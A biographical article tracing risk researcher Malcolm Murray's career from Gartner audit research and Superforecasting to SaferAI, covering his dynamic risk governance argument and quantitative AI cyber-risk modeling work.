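# Malcolm Murray: from corporate risk research to research lead at SaferAI

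## Education and corporate career to 2023

Malcolm Murray is a Swedish risk management specialist who leads research at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Before turning to AI in 2023, he spent eight years in corporate research, studying how large companies divide the work of managing risk. He brought ideas from risk management, some of them disputed within that profession, to a field that had few settled ideas about risk.

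### Studies and first posts

Murray comes from Stockholm. Two profiles list the same three degrees: a master's in business and economics from the Stockholm School of Economics, a Master of International Management from HEC Paris and an MBA from INSEAD. One is from Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication that carried his articles, and the other is from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he later became an affiliate. His profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, instead describes HEC as study abroad, along with a stay at Allegheny College in the United States. None of these profiles gives a graduation year.

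Murray's qualifications include the RIMS-CRMP, a certificate for risk managers. He also earned the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charter, a qualification for investment professionals, but sources differ on whether he still holds it. GovAI writes that he "was a CFA charter holder", while Trends Group's *Malcolm Murray* and Good Judgment's interview *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* describe him as a current holder.

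Murray held "various leadership positions" at Thomson Reuters from 2002 to 2008, according to The Org. He probably spent most of those years at Reuters, because Thomson did not acquire it until 2008, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jim Smith*, a profile of a later chief executive. Trends Group also lists the CEO of Reuters among the people Murray has advised, and Tom Glocer held that job from 2001 until April 2008, according to Communitas Capital's *Tom Glocer*.

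The Org lists Murray as a senior fellow of the Malaysia Blue Ocean Strategy Institute but gives no dates. Blue ocean strategy is a theory by the management scholars W. Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne, who advise firms to create a market without rivals instead of competing in an existing one. *The Blue Ocean Strategy Part 3* (Xavier, 2019) recounts that Malaysia adapted the theory to public services in 2009, hoping for a jump in value at relatively low cost. The government also created the institute, according to *Whenever a blue ocean is created, competition is rendered irrelevant* in Outlook Business. Trends Group adds that Murray advised the country's prime minister. The fellowship most likely fell between 2009 and mid-2015, when his next job began.

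### Audit research at Gartner

Murray worked at Gartner, an American company that sells research and advice to executives. The Org dates the job from June 2015, a year after he qualified as a Superforecaster in a forecasting tournament, to August 2023, when he left to work on AI risk.

Murray may have spent the first two years of this period at CEB, a research company that Gartner bought in April 2017 for about $2.6 billion. In its announcement of the purchase, Gartner (2017) listed its own fields as information technology, marketing and supply chain, and said CEB's included human resources, sales, finance and legal. Audit is much closer to CEB's fields than to Gartner's. A year later, Hall (2018) told CEB's clients in *Gartner Acquisitions* that Gartner was putting its own name on all new CEB material, so a former CEB employee might well write "Gartner" for the whole period. However, The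 Org, GovAI and Trends Group name only Gartner.

According to Gartner's press releases, Murray was vice president of audit research in October 2018, "vice president and fellow" by March 2020 (Gartner, 2020), and chief of research in the Risk & Audit practice by August 2021 (Gartner, 2021). Trends Group gives his last title at the company as Managing Vice President and Chief of Research for Enterprise Risk Management and Internal Audit.

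The clients for this research were mostly chief audit executives, who run internal audit departments. Murray's group asked them what they did and what worried them, then turned the pooled answers into rankings, benchmarks and advice for them. An audit department cannot examine everything in a year, and the group's annual *Audit Plan Hot Spots* report shows its head what other departments are choosing to examine. For the 2019 edition, Gartner surveyed 144 chief audit executives among its clients and interviewed clients and experts. Data and analytics were the main concern. Only 37 percent of organisations had a formal framework for data governance, meaning rules on who may collect, use and keep data, and nearly 70 percent of the audit chiefs put risks from outside suppliers among their top concerns. Murray advised companies to make an inventory of the data they hold, classify it, and then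 review staff training. The following year's edition ranked data governance first, up from second (Gartner, 2019).

A survey like this measures how worried audit chiefs are about a risk such as supplier failure, but not how probable the failure is or what it would cost.

Other studies looked at the audit departments themselves. *Scarcity in Skills and Emerging Tech Hamper Audit Teams* (Murray, 2019) reported on a 2018 survey of more than 300 chief audit executives. Of these, 59 percent had a dedicated data analytics team, up from 46 percent two years before, but the median team had two people. Budget growth had meanwhile dropped from 5 percent to 2 percent. AI was already among the top risks that auditors expected to deal with in the next five years. Murray concluded that no single department could contain digital risk and that the wider business had to take responsibility for it.

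### The three lines of defence

Large companies have several departments that deal with risk. *Enterprise risk management* identifies, assesses and tracks all the risks the company faces. Its work includes advising on risk appetite, the amount of risk a company is willing to take in pursuit of its goals. *Internal audit* independently checks whether the company's controls and risk management work. It reports to the board, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, repeats a common description of it as the board's "eyes and ears" in a position paper.

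The *three lines of defence* model splits the duties between these departments and everyone else. Line managers, the first line, run the business, spot its risks and put controls in place. The second line is made up of oversight functions such as legal, compliance and enterprise risk management, which monitor the first line. Internal audit is the third. In a bank, for instance, the lending desk checks the borrower's income and decides who gets a loan, a risk department sets limits and monitors total lending, and the auditors test whether the checks and limits work.

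The arrangement grew out of practice, largely in finance. *The Three Lines in 2026*, by the risk software company Protecht, traces it to a 2003 paper in which Britain's financial regulator noted that many firms already worked this way. The IIA published its own version in 2013 and spread it internationally, and global banking standards referred to it in 2015. By 2020, according to Gartner, 87 percent of audit departments said their organisation used the model.

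### The case for dynamic risk governance

Murray thought most of them should replace it. His alternative, which Gartner called *dynamic risk governance*, divides duties to suit each risk. Murray (2021), an article in *Dynamic Risk Governance*, is the fullest public version of the argument.

The problem starts with senior managers and the board, who set the strategy but leave the risk and assurance functions (the departments that oversee and check) to settle who manages which risk. Those functions apply a standard template. When a new risk appears, nobody has an overall view, so the company creates another function to handle it. According to Gartner, the numbers of risks and functions both more than doubled in a decade. The functions then concentrate on avoiding overlap. Their leaders were more than three times as likely to want collaboration to prevent duplicate work as to want it to secure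 growth with a sensible balance of risk. Some risks end up with too many controls and others with too few. Business managers, tired of overlapping checks, leave risk out of their decisions, which is most dangerous when they have to decide quickly.

The figures cannot show how much of the growth in departments the three lines model caused, because new privacy and anti-bribery laws would have added departments under almost any model.

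Dynamic risk governance has three parts. The first is to design a separate arrangement for each risk, based on how fast the risk moves, how much of it the company will accept and the company's constraints. A company might keep several layers of review for an accounting rule change it expects years ahead, but assign a ransomware attack to one executive with a short list of named people. Senior management chooses the arrangement because it knows the strategy and can act faster than the board or the assurance functions.

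The second part is to list the tasks the risk requires and give each one to whoever is best placed to do it, whichever line that person belongs to. Murray thinks it hardly matters who owns a risk as long as somebody does. The third part is to ask early what software can do, since automation may reduce the number of departments involved. The company then records in a table who does each task, who answers for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. Senior management and the board review these tables regularly and change them when the strategy changes.

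In a release on 26 March 2020, Gartner quoted Murray calling the response to Covid-19 "a perfect example" of where the three lines and similar approaches do badly. Under his scheme, a company would first quickly decide which senior manager should own governance of the risk, set up a provisional arrangement, and assign the few urgent tasks. In the recovery, it would review the arrangement and add slower work, such as assessing the long-term impact. The example explains the idea well but doesn't test it, because the release names no company where the three lines had worked badly or the alternative had worked better.

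Gartner drew its evidence from a survey of more than 200 organisations, which examined whether traditional or dynamic approaches were associated with better risk management behaviour and outcomes. Good behaviour included, for example, business managers knowing enough to take risk into account in their decisions. Gartner reported that tailoring governance to the risk and putting digital tools first each increased such behaviour by 18 percent, while assigning duties by task increased it by 22 percent. *Why Dynamic Risk Governance Starts With Shared Data* (Murray and Reul, 2022) put the digital effect at 17 percent and called the model "statistically proven" to drive high-quality behaviour.

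The survey can show that flexible governance and good habits occur together, but not that one produces the other, since a company with attentive senior managers may well have both. In its 2020 release, Gartner also didn't say how it chose the organisations or scored behaviour, and it gave no margin of error or figures for outcomes such as losses avoided. Gartner was also selling the framework it studied. The survey therefore gives little more than a reason to try dynamic risk governance.

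Murray and Reul's company examples are more concrete, though they mostly concern the digital part. Internal audit at Standard Bank in South Africa used to send 18 auditors to 40 branches, which took about three months, and replaced these visits with automated daily tests. Royal Bank of Canada's auditors built a dashboard from more than 38 automatic data feeds. At Kraft Heinz, the audit team built a tool that tracks over 100 risk indicators, but the team's head said the aim was to embed the monitoring "within the first and second lines of defense", which are part of the model Murray wanted to replace.

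### What defenders of the three lines answer

The IIA revised its model in July 2020, four months after Gartner's release. It dropped the word "defence" because, as IIA (2020) explained, good decisions about risk also involve seizing opportunities. The revised model meets several of Murray's complaints directly. The IIA states in its position paper that the lines describe roles, not departments, that all of them operate at the same time, and that a company may blend the first and second. Management and the board decide who does what. On this reading, a company could adopt much of dynamic risk governance while keeping the three lines.

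The IIA insists that internal audit be independent. Auditors who help to run a control cannot then give the board an unbiased opinion of it, so they must stay out of management's decisions and not vouch for anything they were recently responsible for. This is a problem for Murray's second part. If tasks go to whoever is best placed, some will go to the auditors, who often know the controls best, and somebody else must then check their work. The IIA allows this only if the company gets its assurance on those tasks elsewhere, but the 2021 article has no comparable safeguard.

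Murray wrote that the revised model was still static and the same for every company, and that it did too little to involve senior management. He added that it had made coordination worse by setting audit further apart from the other functions. The IIA, however, insists that "independence does not imply isolation" and asks for regular contact between auditors and managers. Murray's charge of rigidity is hard to support from the text, but it may still be right about how companies apply it, and other critics make the same complaint from experience. *Stop Defending The Three Lines Of Defense*, from the rival research firm Forrester, calls the model the "single biggest bottleneck" in risk management and says that its neat division does not match how most organisations operate.

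Practice varies. *Unpicking the three lines*, from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, describes financial regulators who push for sharply separate lines, and also Unilever, which has added a fourth. A bank would have much less freedom than Unilever to follow Murray's advice. *Evolution reassessing our lines of defence*, from Britain's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, says that perhaps no model will fit every organisation, but that companies need some common picture of who does what, because controls break down in the gaps between departments.

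The two sides have since moved closer together. The IIA issued a new statement on the three lines model in July 2026, and its newsletter, *Tone at the Top* (2026), quotes the line that the design "should reflect organizational context, risk profile, and governance expectations". That is close to what Murray had asked for, although Protecht finds the statement not materially different from the 2020 version. Gartner was still teaching dynamic risk governance in 2026, nearly three years after Murray left, but it made a narrower claim. According to *Dynamic Technology Risk Governance* (2026), Gartner's description of a conference session for technology chiefs, the three lines "work just fine for slow-moving risks" but fall short on technology.

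## Forecasting and the move into AI risk

Murray took up forecasting as a hobby before he joined Gartner. He estimated the probability of world events, and other people later checked how accurate he had been. He kept forecasting through eight years of corporate research and then applied its methods to AI.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. It wanted to find the best way to collect and combine probability estimates from a crowd. Five university-led teams competed on the same questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania led one team, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers. In an earlier study of 284 experts, Tetlock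 had found that they struggled to beat even simple statistical models.

IARPA graded the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Anna puts the chance that a president will lose office this year at 80 percent, and Ben puts it at 60 percent. If the president loses office, Anna scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If the president stays, Anna's greater confidence gives her the worse score, 0.8² = 0.64 against Ben's 0.6² = 0.36. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

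The tournament used an older version of the score, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer and so doubles the figures for a yes-or-no question. On that scale, random guessing in the second year would have scored 0.53 and the best forecaster scored 0.14, according to Kokotajlo (2019) in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A person who always said 93 percent and was right 93 percent of the time would have scored about 0.13. IARPA also averaged scores over the days a question stayed open, so forecasters scored better if they reached the right answer early.

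The Good Judgment Project won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reported that the project's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60 percent and the other teams by 40 percent. Because the project assigned volunteers at random to different conditions, it could also estimate what had helped. Training in probability and in avoiding common biases improved accuracy by about 10 percent, as did working in teams or prediction markets instead of alone. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35 percent.

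At the end of each year the project also named the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters *Superforecasters* and put them in teams together. Their scores held up the following year. Some of the experts the project consulted had thought the teams were a mistake, because with so many volunteers a few would do well by luck and then score worse the next year. In the second year, five teams of 12 Superforecasters beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth. According to Kokotajlo, about 70 percent of Superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2 percent expected from luck alone. Some of that persistence may come from the flattering label and the better teammates, and Tetlock and colleagues left open how well the same people would have done without the label.

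### Murray's record as a forecaster

Murray learned of the project from a David Brooks column in the New York Times. He doesn't name the column, but it was probably "Forecasting Fox" from March 2013, since the excerpt in Edge's *Forecasting Fox* (2013) mentions that Tetlock was recruiting for a third year. Murray signed up for that season, finished in the top 2 percent and qualified as a Superforecaster in 2014. By then, IARPA had stopped funding the other university teams, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

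He took part in the fourth season as a Superforecaster and kept forecasting when the project became a company, Good Judgment Inc. In his 2026 interview with Good Judgment, Murray called himself a "classic news junkie" who enjoyed having a use for all that reading. He also called the Superforecaster title a "badge of respect" that still gives him extra credibility after more than a decade. The interview includes his placing in Season 3 but no Brier scores.

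Murray thinks forecasting and risk management are both about looking into the future. In each, you think through the uncertainties and ask what would make an event more or less likely. Forecasters also habitually state the answer as a number, which many risk departments don't do. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 to show how words can mislead. The US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at roughly 30 percent but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean better odds.

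The comparison has limits. A risk manager has to decide what to do about an event, which a tournament forecaster never does. Most of IARPA's questions also concerned events less than a year away, and IARPA chose them so that a sensible answer would fall between 10 and 90 percent. Someone estimating whether AI will help terrorists build a biological weapon may be dealing with a much smaller probability, spread over many years, and may never have the forecast scored. Kokotajlo, who reviewed the evidence for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, accepted that it does not directly show how predictable advanced AI is. He still expected the best forecasters' habits to be useful there, because people who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on others. Murray's title is therefore good evidence of his judgement about geopolitics over the next year, but weaker evidence of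 his judgement about AI.

### Leaving Gartner

Murray left Gartner in August 2023 and began working on AI risk full-time. That month he became a research affiliate of GovAI, a nonprofit that began at the University of Oxford in 2018 and became independent in 2021. According to The Org, his work there focused on risk assessment tools for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

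His reasons for the change are not on record. In the Good Judgment interview he says only when he moved, and his GovAI profile doesn't include a reason either. A year after the move, Murray published an essay in his newsletter, *Minimizing Uncertainty*, in which he called advanced AI and climate change the only two important risks of this century. That view may have motivated the move, but he could also have reached it after he changed jobs.

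Sources disagree about how long Murray's affiliation with GovAI lasted. The Org lists it as ending in August 2024, just before he started at SaferAI. However, GovAI's *Team* page still listed him as an affiliate in 2026, with SaferAI as his employer, and Good Judgment also described him as one that year. Most affiliates on GovAI's page have their main job elsewhere, so GovAI probably stopped being Murray's main occupation in August 2024 and he kept the title.

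### Advice to NIST

In April 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on four draft publications about AI. One was a profile of generative AI, which supplemented NIST's general framework for managing AI risk and listed 12 risks and hundreds of actions organisations could take against them. Murray was the first author of a reply written with five GovAI colleagues, and he posted it in his newsletter on 3 June.

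Much of *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) is what a corporate risk manager might say about any list of risks. It says the draft's entry on information security mixes a risk (a model might help hackers) with a missing safeguard (a developer might fail to stop thieves from copying the model). It classes the supply chain problems in another entry, such as badly cleaned data, as "risk drivers", because they make other risks worse without doing harm directly. It also warns about overlapping entries, which make it harder for a company to have one person answer for each risk.

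They suggested six more risks, including job losses from automation and loss of human control over AI systems. They also proposed several ways of sorting the list, for instance by stage of development or by who might cause the harm, because a developer and a supplier of computing power need different things from it. NIST had labelled hundreds of the actions "foundational", which gives companies little help in deciding where to start. They asked NIST to pick out a core set and to separate what a company could do immediately from what depended on immature technology, such as some methods of marking AI-generated content.

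The advice on organisation is more surprising, because it is close to the arrangement that Murray had told Gartner's clients to replace. He and his colleagues wanted AI developers to set up a central risk function, which they described as a "second line" in the three lines model. They also wanted an internal audit function, a board committee on AI risk, and a senior executive in charge of risk who has no responsibility for products.

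The two positions are compatible. At Gartner, Murray had complained that large companies had accumulated too many overlapping functions. Many AI developers did not yet have internal audit at all, and a company needs the functions before it can share out their work more flexibly. The proposals may also owe more to the second author, Jonas Schuett, than to Murray, because the comments cite Schuett's papers in support of most of them.

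Murray's interest in forecasting is clearer in another request. Murray and colleagues wanted developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of key events, in numbers or at least on a partly numerical scale, and to use the estimates when deciding whether to release a model. NIST's draft mentioned risk estimates but didn't specify their form. However, Murray and colleagues could only refer to a forthcoming paper for a method of making the estimates.

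They also asked developers to adopt a safety policy for catastrophic risks, check that they were following it, and have outsiders examine their risk management. Murray returned to the subject of outside review a year later.

### Third-party compliance reviews

A *frontier safety framework* is an AI developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, but outsiders had no easy way to tell whether a company was following its own rules. That month, Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) that companies invite an independent reviewer to check. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews, but the researchers knew of no practical guidance on how to do one.

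Murray, by then at SaferAI, was one of 14 authors. The lead author, Aidan Homewood, worked at GovAI, and the others included Schuett, Lennart Heim and Miles Brundage. GovAI features the paper on Murray's profile.

A compliance review covers only whether the company does what it promised in its framework, so a company with a weak framework could easily pass. Whether the promises are good enough is a question for a separate "adequacy review".

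The authors expect reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because research on audits has found that employees perform better when they know one is coming. A company's board could also learn things from a review that staff had not reported upwards. Some developers judge what risk is acceptable partly by what their rivals have released, so a review showing that a rival is keeping its promises might reduce the pressure to rush.

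Choosing a reviewer is difficult because no kind of firm has all the right skills. The paper compares six kinds on five criteria, including knowledge of AI, experience of compliance reviews and ability to handle secrets. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) do well on everything except knowledge of AI. Firms that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, understand the models but have never done a compliance review. Consulting firms resemble the Big Four but lack the review experience. Specialist AI auditors mostly look at products built on top of the models, and tend to have weaker security. Security auditors can be trusted with secrets but know less about corporate governance. Law firms are good at interviewing people, and in many places legal privilege would protect what they found.

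The authors' answer is to combine firms, usually with one of the Big Four in the lead and AI specialists as subcontractors. METR, one of the institutions behind the paper, could itself be one of those specialists. Homewood and colleagues then set out three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts from several fields |
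| Evidence | Public statements, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also records of daily work, and access to models and systems |
| Test | The framework's own wording | A short set of specific controls | A detailed set of controls |
| Disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key outsiders | A public summary, with fuller results for key outsiders |
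| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | Some plans wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some plans wait until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

The authors think leading companies could manage either of the first two levels in their first review. The minimalist version would prove very little. An accounting firm with almost no knowledge of frontier AI would read high-level documents at a time that suited the company, and the public might learn only that the review had taken place. The authors say that such documents give limited assurance.

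More thorough reviews give reviewers access to more secrets, which they can leak. The paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. It suggests logging every file a reviewer opens and showing the most sensitive documents only in a secure room. Reviews also take money and staff time, which may put them out of reach for smaller developers. Employees may keep quiet for fear of retaliation. A reviewer may also go easy on a client it wants to keep, and a clean report would then create false confidence. The paper recommends hiring a firm that sells the company nothing else, but the company would still choose and pay the reviewer. Most of the paper's evidence about benefits and remedies comes from other industries, such as finance, so it is uncertain how well it applies to AI.

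Vague promises are a different problem. If a framework says only that the company "may" consult outside experts, no reviewer can show that the company broke its promise. One remedy is to turn each promise into controls that a reviewer can verify. For instance, to show that a company keeps its safety analysis up to date after releasing a model, the reviewer might check that the company has named two people to monitor the analysis and reviews possible threats every quarter.

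Another option is to grade how mature each process is, on a five-step scale adapted from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The paper's worked example is a company's promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. The scale runs from a company that makes few or no forecasts to one that consistently forecasts as well as a Superforecaster and whose Brier scores the reviewer can recalculate. The example combines Murray's two earlier specialities, though the paper doesn't identify who wrote the example. The authors thought such grading probably went beyond what a compliance review needs, and left it out of all three levels.

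## Leading research at SaferAI

Murray joined SaferAI in September 2024. Some sources call Murray Research Lead and others Head of Research. Siméon Campos founded the organisation, which develops risk management methods for advanced AI and grades AI companies on how well they manage risk. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that every company SaferAI had graded was far from "strong", a label that required more than 4 points out of 5. It also found that the frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all lacked a defined limit on acceptable risk, a systematic way to look for risks, and risk estimates that were even partly numerical.

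Most of Murray's research at SaferAI has focused on producing the missing numerical estimates of AI risk. Campos and Henry Papadatos led the first paper, on risk management as a whole, and Papadatos and Murray led the next one. Chloé Touzet led a study of how other industries model risk. Otter Quarks led tests of whether AI could stand in for human experts. Steve Barrett, Matt Smith and Alejandro Tlaie Boria helped develop the method that Murray and the others published in December 2025.

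### A framework for AI developers

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), on which Murray was the last of six authors, adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The framework has four parts: finding the risks, analysing them against a limit, reducing them, and organising the company so that people do all this reliably.

The limit is a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues give one example of a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would prefer regulators to set the figure, as in aviation, where American rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until that happens, they want each developer to set its own and write it down.

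A developer can't measure a yearly chance of disaster while it is training a model, so it needs measurable indicators. A *key risk indicator* is a sign of danger, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill. A *key control indicator* shows how well a safeguard works, such as how often users get around it. Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator. In an invented example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of 40 computer security puzzles, must have a certain level of protection against theft to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year. A developer that can't provide that protection must stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues want most of this work done before the final training run, while there is less commercial pressure to release the model.

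Like Murray's earlier advice to NIST, the part on organisation resembles the three lines of defence model, although Campos and colleagues never mention it. Senior managers own the risks and make the decisions, a chief risk officer and a central risk function advise and challenge them, and internal audit checks the work. Campos and colleagues also ask for board oversight, a culture in which employees can safely raise concerns, and public disclosure of risks.

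The governance structure draws only slightly on dynamic risk governance, in that each risk has a named owner and urgent changes go quickly to senior management. Otherwise, the structure is the same for every risk and strictly separates the people who decide from the people who advise.

Campos and colleagues acknowledged that existing methods could not rigorously show that a safeguard keeps risk below the tolerance. Nobody knew how likely $500 million in damage would be if a model scored 60 percent on Cybench.

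### From a test score to a probability

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to make that link for one step of one cyberattack. They asked how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating and deploying malware against a large American company. In an earlier study, professional forecasters had put the chance at 25 percent without AI.

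There were no data on how AI would change the figure, so they used *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts. They ran a form of *Delphi study*, in which participants make estimates, see each other's figures and reasons, and revise their own.

They chose five Cybench puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts had 15 minutes to imagine an AI model that could solve it but nothing harder, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. Of the twenty experts invited, nine took part and seven stayed to the end of the two-hour workshop. Murray and colleagues then discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question, which left five people's estimates for the harder puzzles.

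With the AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, the estimated chance rose from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent. For a model that could solve all of Cybench, it was between 40 and 65 percent. The increase over 25 percent measures *uplift*, how much more able a person or group is to cause harm with AI than without it.

Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. On the second-hardest puzzle, three experts in one group settled on 55 to 60 percent, while two in the other settled on 33 percent. The first three thought many criminal groups have weak technical skills, so a capable AI model would help them a lot. The other two thought real attacks are much messier than isolated puzzles. With so few experts, the average depends heavily on who took part.

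Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not help. The larger uncertainty might be which tests are informative about real attacks. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimates each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

### The December 2025 method

A *risk model* describes the steps from a hazard to a harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines how the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries use such models. All five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable. Even with better estimates, AI developers couldn't offer similar guarantees, because they can't fully explain how their models work.

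Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out how to produce the estimates in six steps.

The researchers first choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, they combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possibilities, then kept a few that were realistic, had happened often or seemed likely to change with AI.

Next they break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the harm from a successful attack. Narrow questions are easier to answer, but a very detailed model may leave out routes that an expert would have considered intuitively.

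The third step is to estimate every figure for a world without AI, mostly from past incidents. An outside expert then checks the results. To test whether such checks catch errors, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but they ran the test only once, with one reviewer.

In the fourth step, the researchers choose a risk indicator for each figure, usually a test of AI ability that current models can't complete. They rank the test's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each figure would change if AI could do the tasks up to a given difficulty.

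Finally, a computer combines the answers. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each figure from the range that expert considered plausible, and calculates the total harm. It repeats this many times and produces a spread of possible totals. The basic calculation is:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The figures in this example are purely illustrative:

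| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of success at each of three stages | 40%, 25%, 50% | 50%, 30%, 50% |
| Chance of success at all three | 5% | 7.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 50 | 108 |
| Harm per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | about $23.8 million |

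The harm more than doubles even though no figure in the table, apart from the totals and the combined chance of success, rises by more than a quarter.

Mistakes multiply in the same way. If each of the six separate estimates with AI were 20 percent too high, the total would be about three times what it should be. Random errors partly cancel out, and the simulation carries each expert's uncertainty through to the result. But it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share, such as too much faith in a particular test. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat some figures as independent that probably aren't. For example, a better chance of success would presumably attract more criminals.

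SaferAI could instead show experts an AI model and ask them directly how much damage it will do. The experts could then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as companies improving their defences after heavy losses. But SaferAI argues that people find narrow questions easier, and that experts answering a broad one may each have a different scenario in mind. Breaking the risk down also shows where it comes from. SaferAI hasn't yet compared the two approaches, so it is not known which is more accurate. It would like to use both and check the detailed estimates against the direct ones.

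### What forecasting added

For the Delphi studies, Murray and colleagues followed an existing procedure but added practices from forecasting. The security experts get forecasting advice and short exercises in judging their own confidence. Each expert then gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lies between those two. Superforecasters question the experts about their reasons during a discussion, and the experts then make their estimates again.

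Like forecasters, Murray and colleagues also want numbers because they make predictions easier to test. A developer's claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to prove wrong, but if the developer's risk model predicts ten times the damage and the damage stays flat, something in the model needs fixing.

Most of the questions put to the experts, however, concern a hypothetical AI model with a precisely specified level of skill, so nobody can score the answers as they would in a tournament. Murray and his colleagues hope to get around this by publishing predictions before other researchers run experiments on uplift. One of their risk models already predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a test based on 40 real software flaws. Security companies should be able to see that rise, so outsiders could check the prediction.

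### Nine cyberattack scenarios

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They included ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure, to see whether AI would help attackers move on to bigger targets. For each scenario they compared three levels of AI: none, the best available in October 2025, and a hypothetical model that could complete both Cybench and BountyBench.

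Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates per round. SaferAI estimated that a study like this costs about $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

For the other eight scenarios, they had Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different security experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. In the scenario that both people and AI had estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 percent lower. As a result, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm than the AI did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and his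 colleagues think the AI-based results may be systematically too low.

The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI skill. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wide ranges, as one would hope, but others were as confident as everyone else.

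Expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing showed the largest increase. Expected harm was higher still with the hypothetical model. AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse, and no single factor, such as the number of attempts, explained most of the increase. AI models have improved a lot since October 2025, so these results no longer describe the best models available.

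In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm was lower with AI. Claude had lowered several figures slightly, reasoning that the AI tools of the time would hinder some attackers, and these reductions multiplied into a large drop. But its ranges were also narrower than the original ones and left less room for very large losses, which alone lowers the average. The drop is therefore weak evidence that AI made these attacks less harmful.

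The researchers separated three kinds of uplift:

- *Efficacy uplift* is an increase in the chance that an attack succeeds. It appeared in seven scenarios with the AI of October 2025, but not in data theft or espionage.
- *Volume uplift* is an increase in the number of attacks. It was largest in phishing and data theft.
- *Target uplift* is a move towards larger or better-defended victims. The ransomware results showed no clear sign of it, and the infrastructure results were mixed.

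In the table above, efficacy uplift would be 1.5 (7.5 percent divided by 5 percent) and volume uplift 1.44 (1,440 attempts divided by 1,000).

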